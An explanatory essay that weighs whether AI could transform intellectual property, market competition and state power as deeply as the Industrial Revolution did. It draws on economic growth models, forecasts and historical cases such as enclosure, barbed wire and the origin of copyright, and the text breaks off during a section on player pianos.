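# Could AI change intellectual property, competition and the power of states as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did?

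## What the comparison with the Industrial Revolution claims

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The Industrial Revolution was the move to machine production and sustained growth that began in Britain between about 1760 and 1840. It also changed property law, the size of firms and the balance of power between states. Whether AI could change these as much is a separate question from how fast economies will grow.

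Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists four economists as the statement's organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Korinek was on leave at the time to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at the AI company Anthropic, as Buie-Moltz reported in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and numbered nearly 2,000 within two days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Commercial interest may explain some of the signatures, but it is unlikely to explain that of Daron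 Acemoglu of MIT, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, calls the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity.

ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) pointed out that the text has only four sentences. The signatories write that AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this "could" drive a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They mention large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity, and they call for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. They give no probability and no measure of size, and they don't mention intellectual property, competition or the power of states. Axios attributed the breadth of the agreement to wording that was "tight and vague". The signatures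 therefore show that many economists take the possibility seriously, but they provide very little evidence about any particular effect.

Some organisers individually went a little further. Agrawal said that AI might severely concentrate wealth, depending on how societies rebuild their political and economic systems. Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made the sharpest public objection, which was about policy. He granted that AI "might have big effects" but thought it absurd for policymakers to steer a technology before they understood it, and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu defended steering, arguing that the industry's present aim amounts to displacing people from meaningful work. Neither disputed the historical comparison.

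### What makes AI transformative

The signatories call for an economics of "transformative AI", a term with a definite history. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in May 2016. For Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. Because that wording leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

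- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined as a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. This definition is based on the machine's abilities, while Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is based on its effects on the world. An AI system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could be transformative without being general, because it could speed up technological progress enormously and still fail at many things people do with ease. A general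 system that isn't transformative is harder to imagine but possible, since it would change little if it cost too much to run or if governments kept it out of use.

Readers often underestimate how large a change the term refers to. Open Philanthropy found that most readers confused it with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To correct this, its staff charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change in these measures after the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that consulting firms were already describing AI as transforming business, but that such effects fell far short of Karnofsky's standard.

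If "transformative" means "as consequential as the Industrial Revolution", then the claim that transformative AI would rival the Industrial Revolution is true by definition. The definition leaves open whether the AI that companies are building will have effects on that scale, and whether those effects would include changes in who owns things, who dominates markets and which states prevail. An economy could in principle grow tenfold without any change in its patent law, its leading firms or its rank among states.

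### The historical yardstick

The size of the Industrial Revolution depends on what one measures. According to Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652. By 1850 the rate had settled at about 1.02%, where it stayed until 1913. Income per person would take nearly a thousand years to double at the earlier rate and about 68 years at the later one. Yet total output never grew at a pace that would be remarkable today. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, puts British growth in the strongest years at 2.3% annually, close to the American average since 2000. The period was distinctive because growth rose and did not fall back.

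Economists explain such a shift largely by technical progress, which they usually measure as total factor productivity: output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the standard calculation, its growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of extra capital and extra labour, each weighted by its share of income:

growth of productivity = growth of output − *a* × growth of capital − (1 − *a*) × growth of labour

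Suppose capital earns a third of income, so *a* = 1/3. If output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, productivity grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) base their definition on this measure in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, a working paper that later appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. In the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises, AI counts as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times the historical average. This threshold differs from Karnofsky's and is easier to check. Clancy's figures show a roughly fifteenfold acceleration, but in output per person rather than total factor productivity, and from a starting rate of almost zero. The measure also has gaps. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue that national accounts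 miss free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. Total factor productivity also does not measure how the gains are distributed.

Steam power and electricity had such wide effects because they were general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology is used in most sectors, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. The spinning jenny changed how yarn was made, whereas the steam engine was used to drain mines, drive mills and pull trains. Each use required new machinery and new ways of organising work. Much of a general-purpose technology's effect comes from such further inventions, and the effect is delayed because they take time to develop.

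The case that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, or more, rests on the idea that it might make intelligence abundant. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which opens a conference volume, describes the decisive change as a move from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is cheap to reproduce. Korinek's separate essay, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, takes as its precedent the shift from the Malthusian age, when population growth absorbed most gains in output, to the industrial age. The argument is plausible, but it assumes AI systems that match people across nearly all mental work. The conference organisers explicitly asked contributors to take such a technology as given and work out what would follow.

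The economic historian Adam Tooze distrusts the use of historical precedents. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he observes that popular analogies tend to imply a happy ending, such as the defeat of fascism or the control of the nuclear arms race. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is open to the same objection, since readers know that living standards eventually rose. A precedent is more useful for answering narrow questions about one field at a time.

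### Property, competition and state power

A property right is a claim, enforceable in court, to use a thing, keep others from using it, and sell or license it. Intellectual property extends such rights to ideas and expression, in three main forms. A patent gives an inventor control over the making, use and sale of an invention, usually for 20 years from filing, in return for publishing how it works. Copyright covers expression, such as prose, music or computer code, but not the underlying idea, and in most countries it lasts for the author's life plus 50 or 70 years. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. It has no fixed term, but it gives no protection against a rival who makes the same discovery independently. Any number of people can use a formula at once, unlike a field. In all three forms, the law deliberately creates scarcity by restricting use, in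 order to reward whoever produced the idea or expression.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above its costs without losing its customers to rivals. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or assets. A common measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, sums the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four firms with equal shares score 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, the score is 5,200. High concentration often goes with market power but does not prove it. Two firms with near-identical products may undercut each other until their prices fall to cost, and a lone seller may keep prices low to avoid attracting competitors.

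State power means the resources a government can use for its own ends: tax revenue, armed forces, industrial capacity, and control over goods that other states cannot do without. National output limits these resources but does not measure them. A government that cannot tax or direct the largest companies in its territory is weaker than one would expect from the country's wealth.

Intellectual property, competition and state power affect one another. A patent is a legal monopoly, so intellectual property law helps decide how many firms compete. Competition in turn affects the power of states. *Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, argues that an economic question becomes a geopolitical one when production of an essential input is concentrated in a few foreign firms. On power within a country, the paper follows the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued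 that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal treated most of this as unresolved. Their agenda sets out nine "Grand Challenges", two of which correspond to competition and state power. Under "concentration of decision-making and power", they took the success of ever-larger models as a sign that the industry would have few firms, and the success of open-source models and of cheap models with nearly equal performance as a sign of more rivalry. They asked whether one AI system, a handful or a great many would prevail, and whether large retailers and manufacturers would increase their advantage over small ones or lose it as expertise became available to everyone. Under "geoeconomics", the use of economic strength to influence other countries, they asked how AI would change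 deterrence, alliances and the balance of power among states.

The agenda has no such heading for intellectual property. The blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces the working paper's 21 questions in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*, and none of them mentions patents or copyright. The closest the agenda comes is a question, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, about how to create incentives for producing useful, high-quality information. This question covers the economic problem behind intellectual property but not the law.

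### Three tests of depth

Comparing AI with steam or electricity in these fields requires a standard that does not depend on how impressive the technology is, and three tests provide one.

**Rules** change when the law changes on who may own, sell or control something. A new statute, a treaty or a court decision that overturns earlier doctrine counts. A judge applying an old copyright act to a new machine does not, however much money is at stake.

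**Shares.** Did ownership, market shares or shares of world output change, and by how much? Growth alone does not meet this test, because two countries that both triple their output keep the same relative position. If one grows by 5% a year and the other by 2%, the ratio of their outputs doubles in about 24 years. Even then, one has to ask how much of the shift the technology caused.

**Duration** is how long the change took and whether it lasted. Early evidence can mislead in either direction. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to appear. A quiet first few years would not rule out a deep change later, but a claim that an outcome is already guaranteed is very hard to check until long afterwards.

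The railway shows how the answers can differ. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by 1850 Britain had about 6,000 miles of track. Railway companies needed land from owners who did not want to sell, and Parliament let them buy it compulsorily through a separate act for each line. Canal builders had acquired land the same way, but the railways did so on a larger scale, and in 1845 the Lands Clauses Consolidation Act gave such purchases a standard legal form. Cochrane's picture of an unsteered steam engine is therefore incomplete, since legislators authorised the routes on which it ran. Compulsory purchase remains part of English law. The railway meets the test of changing the rules for land, but the basic principles of patent law stayed much the same.

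Market shares changed more and were less stable. Trains took most long-distance passengers from the stagecoaches within a few years of reaching a route. The industry became concentrated only some ninety years after the first intercity line opened, when the Railways Act 1921 merged about 120 companies into four. The state took over those four in 1948, by which time cars and lorries were drawing traffic back to the roads.

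Railways gave some states a brief gain in power over their rivals. In 1866 Prussia moved its armies towards the Austrian frontier on five railway lines while Austria relied on one, and Prussia won the war in seven weeks. Other governments then built their own lines and drew up their own mobilisation timetables. The railway's own effect on shares of world output is harder to establish, because coal, iron, steamships and trade were all expanding at the same time.

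## How large and how fast the change could be

An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 139 years at 0.5%, 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. Forecasts for an economy with advanced AI span this whole range, and the difference matters for law and politics as well as for incomes. Over the 20-year term of a patent, an economy becomes about one and a half times as large if it grows by 2% a year, and about 190 times as large if it grows by 30%.

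Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defined "explosive growth" as world output growing 30% a year, ten times the average rate since 1900. The electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken about seven years if it had happened ten times as fast. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of explosive growth by 2100 was about 25%, compared with about 40% for stagnation.

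### The argument for explosive growth

More machinery normally brings diminishing returns. In Davidson's example, a billion new laptops would help the workers who most need them, but the tenth billion would do very little because nobody would be free to use them. In the standard model, where capital earns a third of income, doubling all capital with the same workforce multiplies output by 2^(1/3), an increase of only about 26%.

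If AI systems can do everything that workers do, this limit disappears, since doubling the machines also doubles the workforce and therefore output. Growth then depends on how much output people reinvest:

growth = (share of output invested ÷ ratio of capital to output) − depreciation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an investment share of 20% of output, a capital-to-output ratio of 2.5 and annual depreciation of 5%. These values give growth of 3% a year, which is an ordinary rate. To reach 30% with the same investment share, the entire capital stock would have to be worth only about seven months' output. Replacing labour is therefore not enough. Machines must also become much cheaper or more productive, so the argument has to include research.

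Davidson bases this part of the argument on a theory of long-run growth. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas. World output took perhaps 3,000 years to double in 8000 BCE, but only 20 to 30 years by 1900. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they grew richer. This broke the loop between population and ideas, and the growth rate levelled off. AI could restore the loop. New ideas would lead to better chips, better software and more wealth, which would make it possible to run more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas.

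The historical support for this theory is thin. Davidson cites a study by Michael Kremer of five isolated regions. Their technology levels in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, but five regions is a small sample, and figures for the ancient world are highly uncertain. Most papers on long-run growth instead describe a single structural change around the time of the Industrial Revolution, which gives much less reason to expect another acceleration.

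### Whether AI can replace researchers

The loop would probably close first in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three conditions that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology helps to produce its successor, as most technologies do. Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI systems to speed up progress without growth in human labour or in compute, the computing capacity used to train and run them. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities become infinite in finite time. AI companies already report that their models speed up their research, but this establishes only that a feedback loop exists.

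Running more copies of an AI system does not help with tasks that none of the copies can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models both the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform and its research output per unit of compute on those tasks. A model that ignores this difference implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Experiments also need compute and training needs data, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats both as possible limits on the pace of progress, although a growing economy could pay for more of each.

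In mathematics, AI has progressed far faster than specialists expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Open-ended research has gone less well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers they had AI agents write. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results and other tasks. A computer can check a proof, but whether a research question was worth asking is much harder to check. The premise that AI can replace research labour therefore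 looks strong for part of research and unproven for the rest.

### The bottleneck objection

The most developed reply to the explosive-growth argument is that tasks which stay slow come to limit the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" and combine tasks with this formula:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* the economy performs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With two tasks and σ = 1/2, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the economy performs 2 units of each task, output is 1. If AI then supplies an unlimited amount of the first task, output rises only to 2.

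The same reasoning gives the gain from automating any set of tasks perfectly and at once. If those tasks make up a share *s* of current output, automating them multiplies total output by (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ = 1/2 unlimited free software would add only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that the work people could do at a computer accounts for a third of output. Unlimited amounts of that work would add about 19% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value, but 50% if σ is 1/2 and nearly 240% if σ is 3/4. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite. The objection therefore depends on the evidence that σ is low. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5.

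Output could rise a lot even if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is low. With σ = 0.3, perfect automation of 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. At the rate Britain's income per person grew after 1850, a 3.6-fold rise would take more than 120 years.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated gradual automation of both research and production. In one version, machines improve at the rate they have across American private business. Annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Annual growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Feedback in this model is explosive when a measure of its strength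 exceeds 1. The measure is 0.95 with the private-business figures and 2.06 with the computer-industry figures, so the slow forecast is close to the threshold. But even if every task can eventually be automated in the private-business version, its projected path looks no different for the next 75 years.

The historical inputs are less solid than the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks firms had automated by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. *Some Simple Economics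 of AGI* (2026), by contrast, identifies human verification as the last weak link. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the essential human oversight that makes up the other 1% would still hold back growth.

Some effects of AI could come early even if growth is slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. For example, someone could use AI to hack the financial system before the rest of the economy is automated.

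### How long earlier technologies took

The Industrial Revolution went slowly for much the same reason. In 1992 the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew about 1% a year from 1760 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had earlier estimated about 3% for the second period. Cotton spinning grew very fast, but it was a small part of an economy in which farming, building and most crafts changed little. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that national averages hide how radically some regions and kinds of work changed. AI could likewise change particular industries deeply even if total output grows slowly.

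Steam power's contribution came later still. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2004) calculated that steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity before 1830, and about 0.4 points at its peak between 1850 and 1870. Kishtainy explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) that the industries that used steam early were too small to have much effect on the national figure.

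Electricity took about four decades to reach most American factory machinery. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1899 and did not drive half until around 1920. Paul David's 1990 study, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, traced the delay to factory design. Owners first used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Owners often waited to do this until the old plant wore out.

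In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Generative AI has spread much faster. The San Francisco Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* reports that 37% of American workers used it in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. But Comin and Hobijn measured only the time until a technology arrives in a country. David's delay concerns the reorganisation that follows, and a fast start is weak evidence of how long that will take.

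Electricity and computers did not raise the long-run growth rate of the United States. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), citing an article by Jones, reports that income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The author adds that the country may have needed this series of inventions just to sustain that rate. If so, AI could be as important as electricity without changing the growth rate.

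### What separates the forecasts

In January 2026 the economists who advise the US president collected nine estimates of AI's effect on output. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) gives the lowest to Daron Acemoglu and the highest to Robin Hanson, with Goldman Sachs and a paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements in between. All except Hanson's concern the level of output. Spreading each effect evenly over ten years makes them easier to compare:

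| Estimate | Reported effect of AI | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | US output 0.9–1.6% higher after 10 years | 0.1–0.2 points of extra growth |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | World output 7% higher after 10 years | 0.7 points of extra growth |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | US output 20–45% higher after 10 years | 1.8–3.8 points of extra growth |
| Hanson (2001) | World output growing by 45% a year | 45% total growth |

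The figure 45% appears in two rows of the table. In one it is the total increase in output after ten years, which makes output 1.45 times as large. In the other it is the annual growth rate, which would make output about 41 times as large after ten years. The April 2026 version of the table, in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, omits Hanson's figure, which appears in the text instead.

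Acemoglu gets his low figure by multiplying three estimates: AI can affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, and automating a task saves about 14% of its cost. The result is a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade. He lowers this to below 0.53% because many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success from which AI could learn. The effect on output is larger because higher productivity attracts investment. The calculation leaves out AI that invents new products or speeds up research, and AI has become considerably more capable since 2024. In reply, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs and got about 0.7 points of extra productivity growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

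Hanson assumed that machines can do every human task, so capital can replace labour completely. The Council considers that case outside the scope of its analysis, and the other estimates in its table all assume that AI replaces labour only in part. The highest of these come from scenarios by Aldasoro and colleagues in which AI affects every sector to some degree. The OECD working paper *Miracle or Myth?* estimates 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which is between the estimates of Acemoglu and Aldasoro.

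In later work, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the disagreement concerns AI itself. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they surveyed economists, AI industry and policy experts, forecasters with strong track records, and the public. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. The economists forecast only 3.5% even under a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance that either this scenario or a "moderate" one, in which AI is an effective collaborator, would occur.

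The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly traces the divide largely to the weight economists give to weak links. But an economy in which AI outperforms people at most physical and mental work has few historical parallels, and a forecast of 3.5% for such an economy implies that bottlenecks, regulation or slow adoption would cancel most of AI's effect. The economists may be right, but the record of earlier technologies supports their view only indirectly.

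### The evidence up to December 2026

Investment in AI is large enough to show up in national accounts. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that it added to US output at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Investment in American railways rose from 0.2% of output in 1830 to a peak of 2.6% in 1854. The AI figure is a contribution to growth and the railway figure is a share of output, so they are not directly comparable, but the Council's staff could not find a closer comparison.

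The Council also wrote that the boom was "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates" of AI's effect, but that inference is weak. An annualised 1.3% over half a year raises output by about 0.65%, which is below Acemoglu's range. More importantly, building a data centre counts towards output even if its computers never make anyone more productive.

Software offers a more direct test, since programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched users of AI tools with similar developers who did not use them. Successive generations of tools raised the number of code changes by 40%, then 140%, then 180%. The gains were smaller at later stages of development, with increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases, according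 to MIT Sloan's account of the study. More new apps reached the app stores, but total app use did not rise.

From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, if coding made up 60% of the cost of a release, unlimited free coding would raise releases by about 36%. The estimate is the best current evidence for the bottleneck objection, but it describes teams in which people still did most of the reviewing, testing and planning, and it will no longer apply if AI takes over those tasks too.

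Todd compared forecasts with results and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI's capabilities. Todd, more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on total output or employment by now. Revenue of $100 billion is roughly 0.1% of world output.

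Kapoor and colleagues expect this gap to persist, because people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless call AI transformative and reject the idea that institutions are fixed. They ask whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it. If regulators could allow it safely, how quickly AI changes medicine would depend partly on legislation.

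## How earlier technologies changed what could be owned

*Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1967) argues that a property right appears when the gain from excluding other people exceeds the cost of defining and enforcing the exclusion. Economists still start from this theory when explaining why some things become property and others do not. A new technology can change either the gain or the cost, by making a thing more valuable or by making it cheaper to mark out and guard.

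Demsetz's main example is the fur trade around Quebec. When the Montagnais (Innu) hunted only for their own food and clothing, each hunter's catch left slightly fewer animals for the others, but the loss was too small to be worth preventing. A Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them recorded no private land. European traders then raised the value of furs and the scale of hunting, so overhunting did more harm. By 1723 hunters were marking trees with their crests to keep others out, and by the middle of the century their territories were fairly stable. A starving man could still eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail. No such rights developed on the south-western plains, where the animals had less commercial value and wandered over such wide areas that boundaries would have been harder to maintain and less useful.

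Demsetz chose the story because it fits the theory, and he conceded that a rigorous test would need extensive empirical work. Economists have since measured the effects of two large changes in the control of land.

### English enclosure

In 1750 the land in over a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Farmers owned scattered strips in large open fields, where their neighbours could graze animals after the harvest. Villagers also had rights to pasture livestock, cut turf for fuel and dig clay on common land. Enclosure ended these rights and regrouped the strips into compact, fenced farms.

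New farming methods increased the gains from enclosing land. Turnips and rotations with nitrogen-fixing crops restored soil fertility, but farmers who shared an open field had to agree to use them. Enclosing an entire parish was difficult because every landowner had to consent. Parliament made it easier by letting the owners of about three-quarters of the land by value obtain an act that bound the other owners. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* dates parliamentary enclosure from around 1700 to about 1900, by which time nearly all of England was in private, consolidated ownership.

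Comparing enclosed with unenclosed parishes is misleading, because places that had already enclosed piecemeal had less reason to petition Parliament. Committees made up largely of local members of Parliament vetted the petitions, and some areas had higher pass rates than others. In *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) used this accident of procedure to predict whether a parish would enclose, based on the pass rate of nearby petitions and leaving out the parish itself. They estimate that enclosure between 1750 and 1830 raised wheat yields by 45%, with a margin of error from about 8% to 82%. They also estimate that it raised the Gini coefficient of land values by 0.22, from an average of 0.74. The coefficient is 0 when all holdings are equal and approaches 1 when one owner has everything.

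The 45% gain applies only to parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chances in Parliament. Heldring and colleagues estimate that the effect was 75–78% smaller for the average parish, which implies a gain of 10 or 11%. That is closer to Robert Allen's findings. He found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed farms in a sample of 231, and later a gain in wheat yields of only 1.9%. His first sample came from the travels of the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who seems to have met the farmers at the York races. Enclosure probably raised output, but the size of the gain in a typical village is still uncertain.

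### Barbed wire

Homesteaders on the American plains had secure title to their land but could not keep cattle off it. Most plains states required farmers to fence livestock out, and a farmer without a "lawful fence" had no claim to compensation for trampled crops. Timber for fences was scarce and expensive to transport. In 1874 Joseph Glidden, an Illinois farmer, patented a practical form of barbed wire. A hundred pounds of it cost $20 that year, $4.20 in 1885 and $1.80 in 1897.

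In *Barbed Wire*, Hornbeck (2010) compared counties in six states by how much woodland they had. Cheap wire mattered most where farmers had no timber, so its arrival should have helped those counties most. Between 1880 and 1900, the share of farmland that farmers had cleared, ploughed or otherwise improved rose 19 percentage points more in counties with no woodland than in counties with 6% woodland. Hornbeck found no comparable change before 1880, after 1900, or between counties with 6% and 12% woodland.

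Wire also helped farmers manage their own herds, so some of the gain may not have come from keeping out other people's animals. But cattle ruin grain and do much less damage to hay. During the 1880s, grain yields rose by 29% more in the treeless counties while hay yields did not change, which suggests that protection mattered. Hornbeck values the total benefit to farmers at $103 million, or about 0.9% of American output in 1880.

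Nebraska had already tried to solve the problem by law. In 1871 it made cattle owners liable for damage to unfenced crops, yet over the following decade its treeless counties fell further behind in improving their land. They caught up only in the 1880s, when farmers fenced their land with wire. A right that farmers could not enforce was worth little to them, as Demsetz's theory implies. Ranchers and farmers fought over the new fences, and cut many of them, until the late 1880s. The farmers won, mostly by building fences, and their legal titles did not change.

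### Printing and the origin of copyright

A scribe who copied a book by hand saved almost nothing by working from another scribe's copy. A printer, however, spent most of the money before producing the first copy, and a rival who reprinted a book that had already sold well avoided both the author's fee and the risk of failure. Printers therefore had much to gain from excluding rivals from the start.

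In England, booksellers were the first to control the right to print books. William Caxton set up the country's first press in 1476, and in 1557 Queen Mary gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control of nearly all printing. A member who entered a title in the company's register gained the exclusive and perpetual right to print it, which was easy to enforce while a single guild ran the trade. Authors could not hold this right because they could not belong to the company (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*).

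The guild's position later depended on the Licensing Act of 1662, which combined censorship with protection for registered titles. The philosopher John Locke lobbied against renewing it, complaining of a "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" that sold badly printed classics at excessive prices. He proposed limiting protection to 50 or 70 years. The House of Commons let the act lapse in 1695. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) attributes that decision more to the guild's monopoly than to freedom of speech.

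In December 1709 leading booksellers petitioned for a new law to secure their "property" in books. The draft bill treated that property as beyond dispute and set no time limit. Parliament struck out the claim and renamed the bill an act "for the Encouragement of Learning". The act, now known as the Statute of Anne, passed in April 1710. It gave new books 14 years of protection, plus another 14 if the author was still alive, and gave books already in print 21 years. Anyone could now own a copyright, including the author. The historian John Feather nevertheless reads the act as a victory for a few rich London firms. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710*, disagrees, citing provisions that hurt those firms, such as price controls and an exception for importing books in foreign languages.

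The booksellers then argued that a perpetual right had always existed under the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. In 1769 the Court of King's Bench agreed, in a dispute over James Thomson's poem *The Seasons* (Deazley, *Commentary on Millar v. Taylor (1769)*, 2008). Five years later the House of Lords reversed that result in a case over the same poem. Deazley's *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)* (2008) counts most of the judges who advised the Lords as favouring the perpetual right, but the peers voted against it. Lord Camden warned that it would lock up learning in the hands of a few booksellers, who would charge whatever they liked. The booksellers turned to Parliament again, but their bill stalled in the Lords.

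### The player piano

A player piano plays music from holes punched in a roll of paper. By 1902 Americans owned more than 70,000 of them, and manufacturers were making at least a million rolls a year, generally without paying the composers. As Cronin recounts in *Musical Works in Dispute*, the publisher White-Smith sued the roll maker Apollo over two songs because it feared losing income from sheet music.

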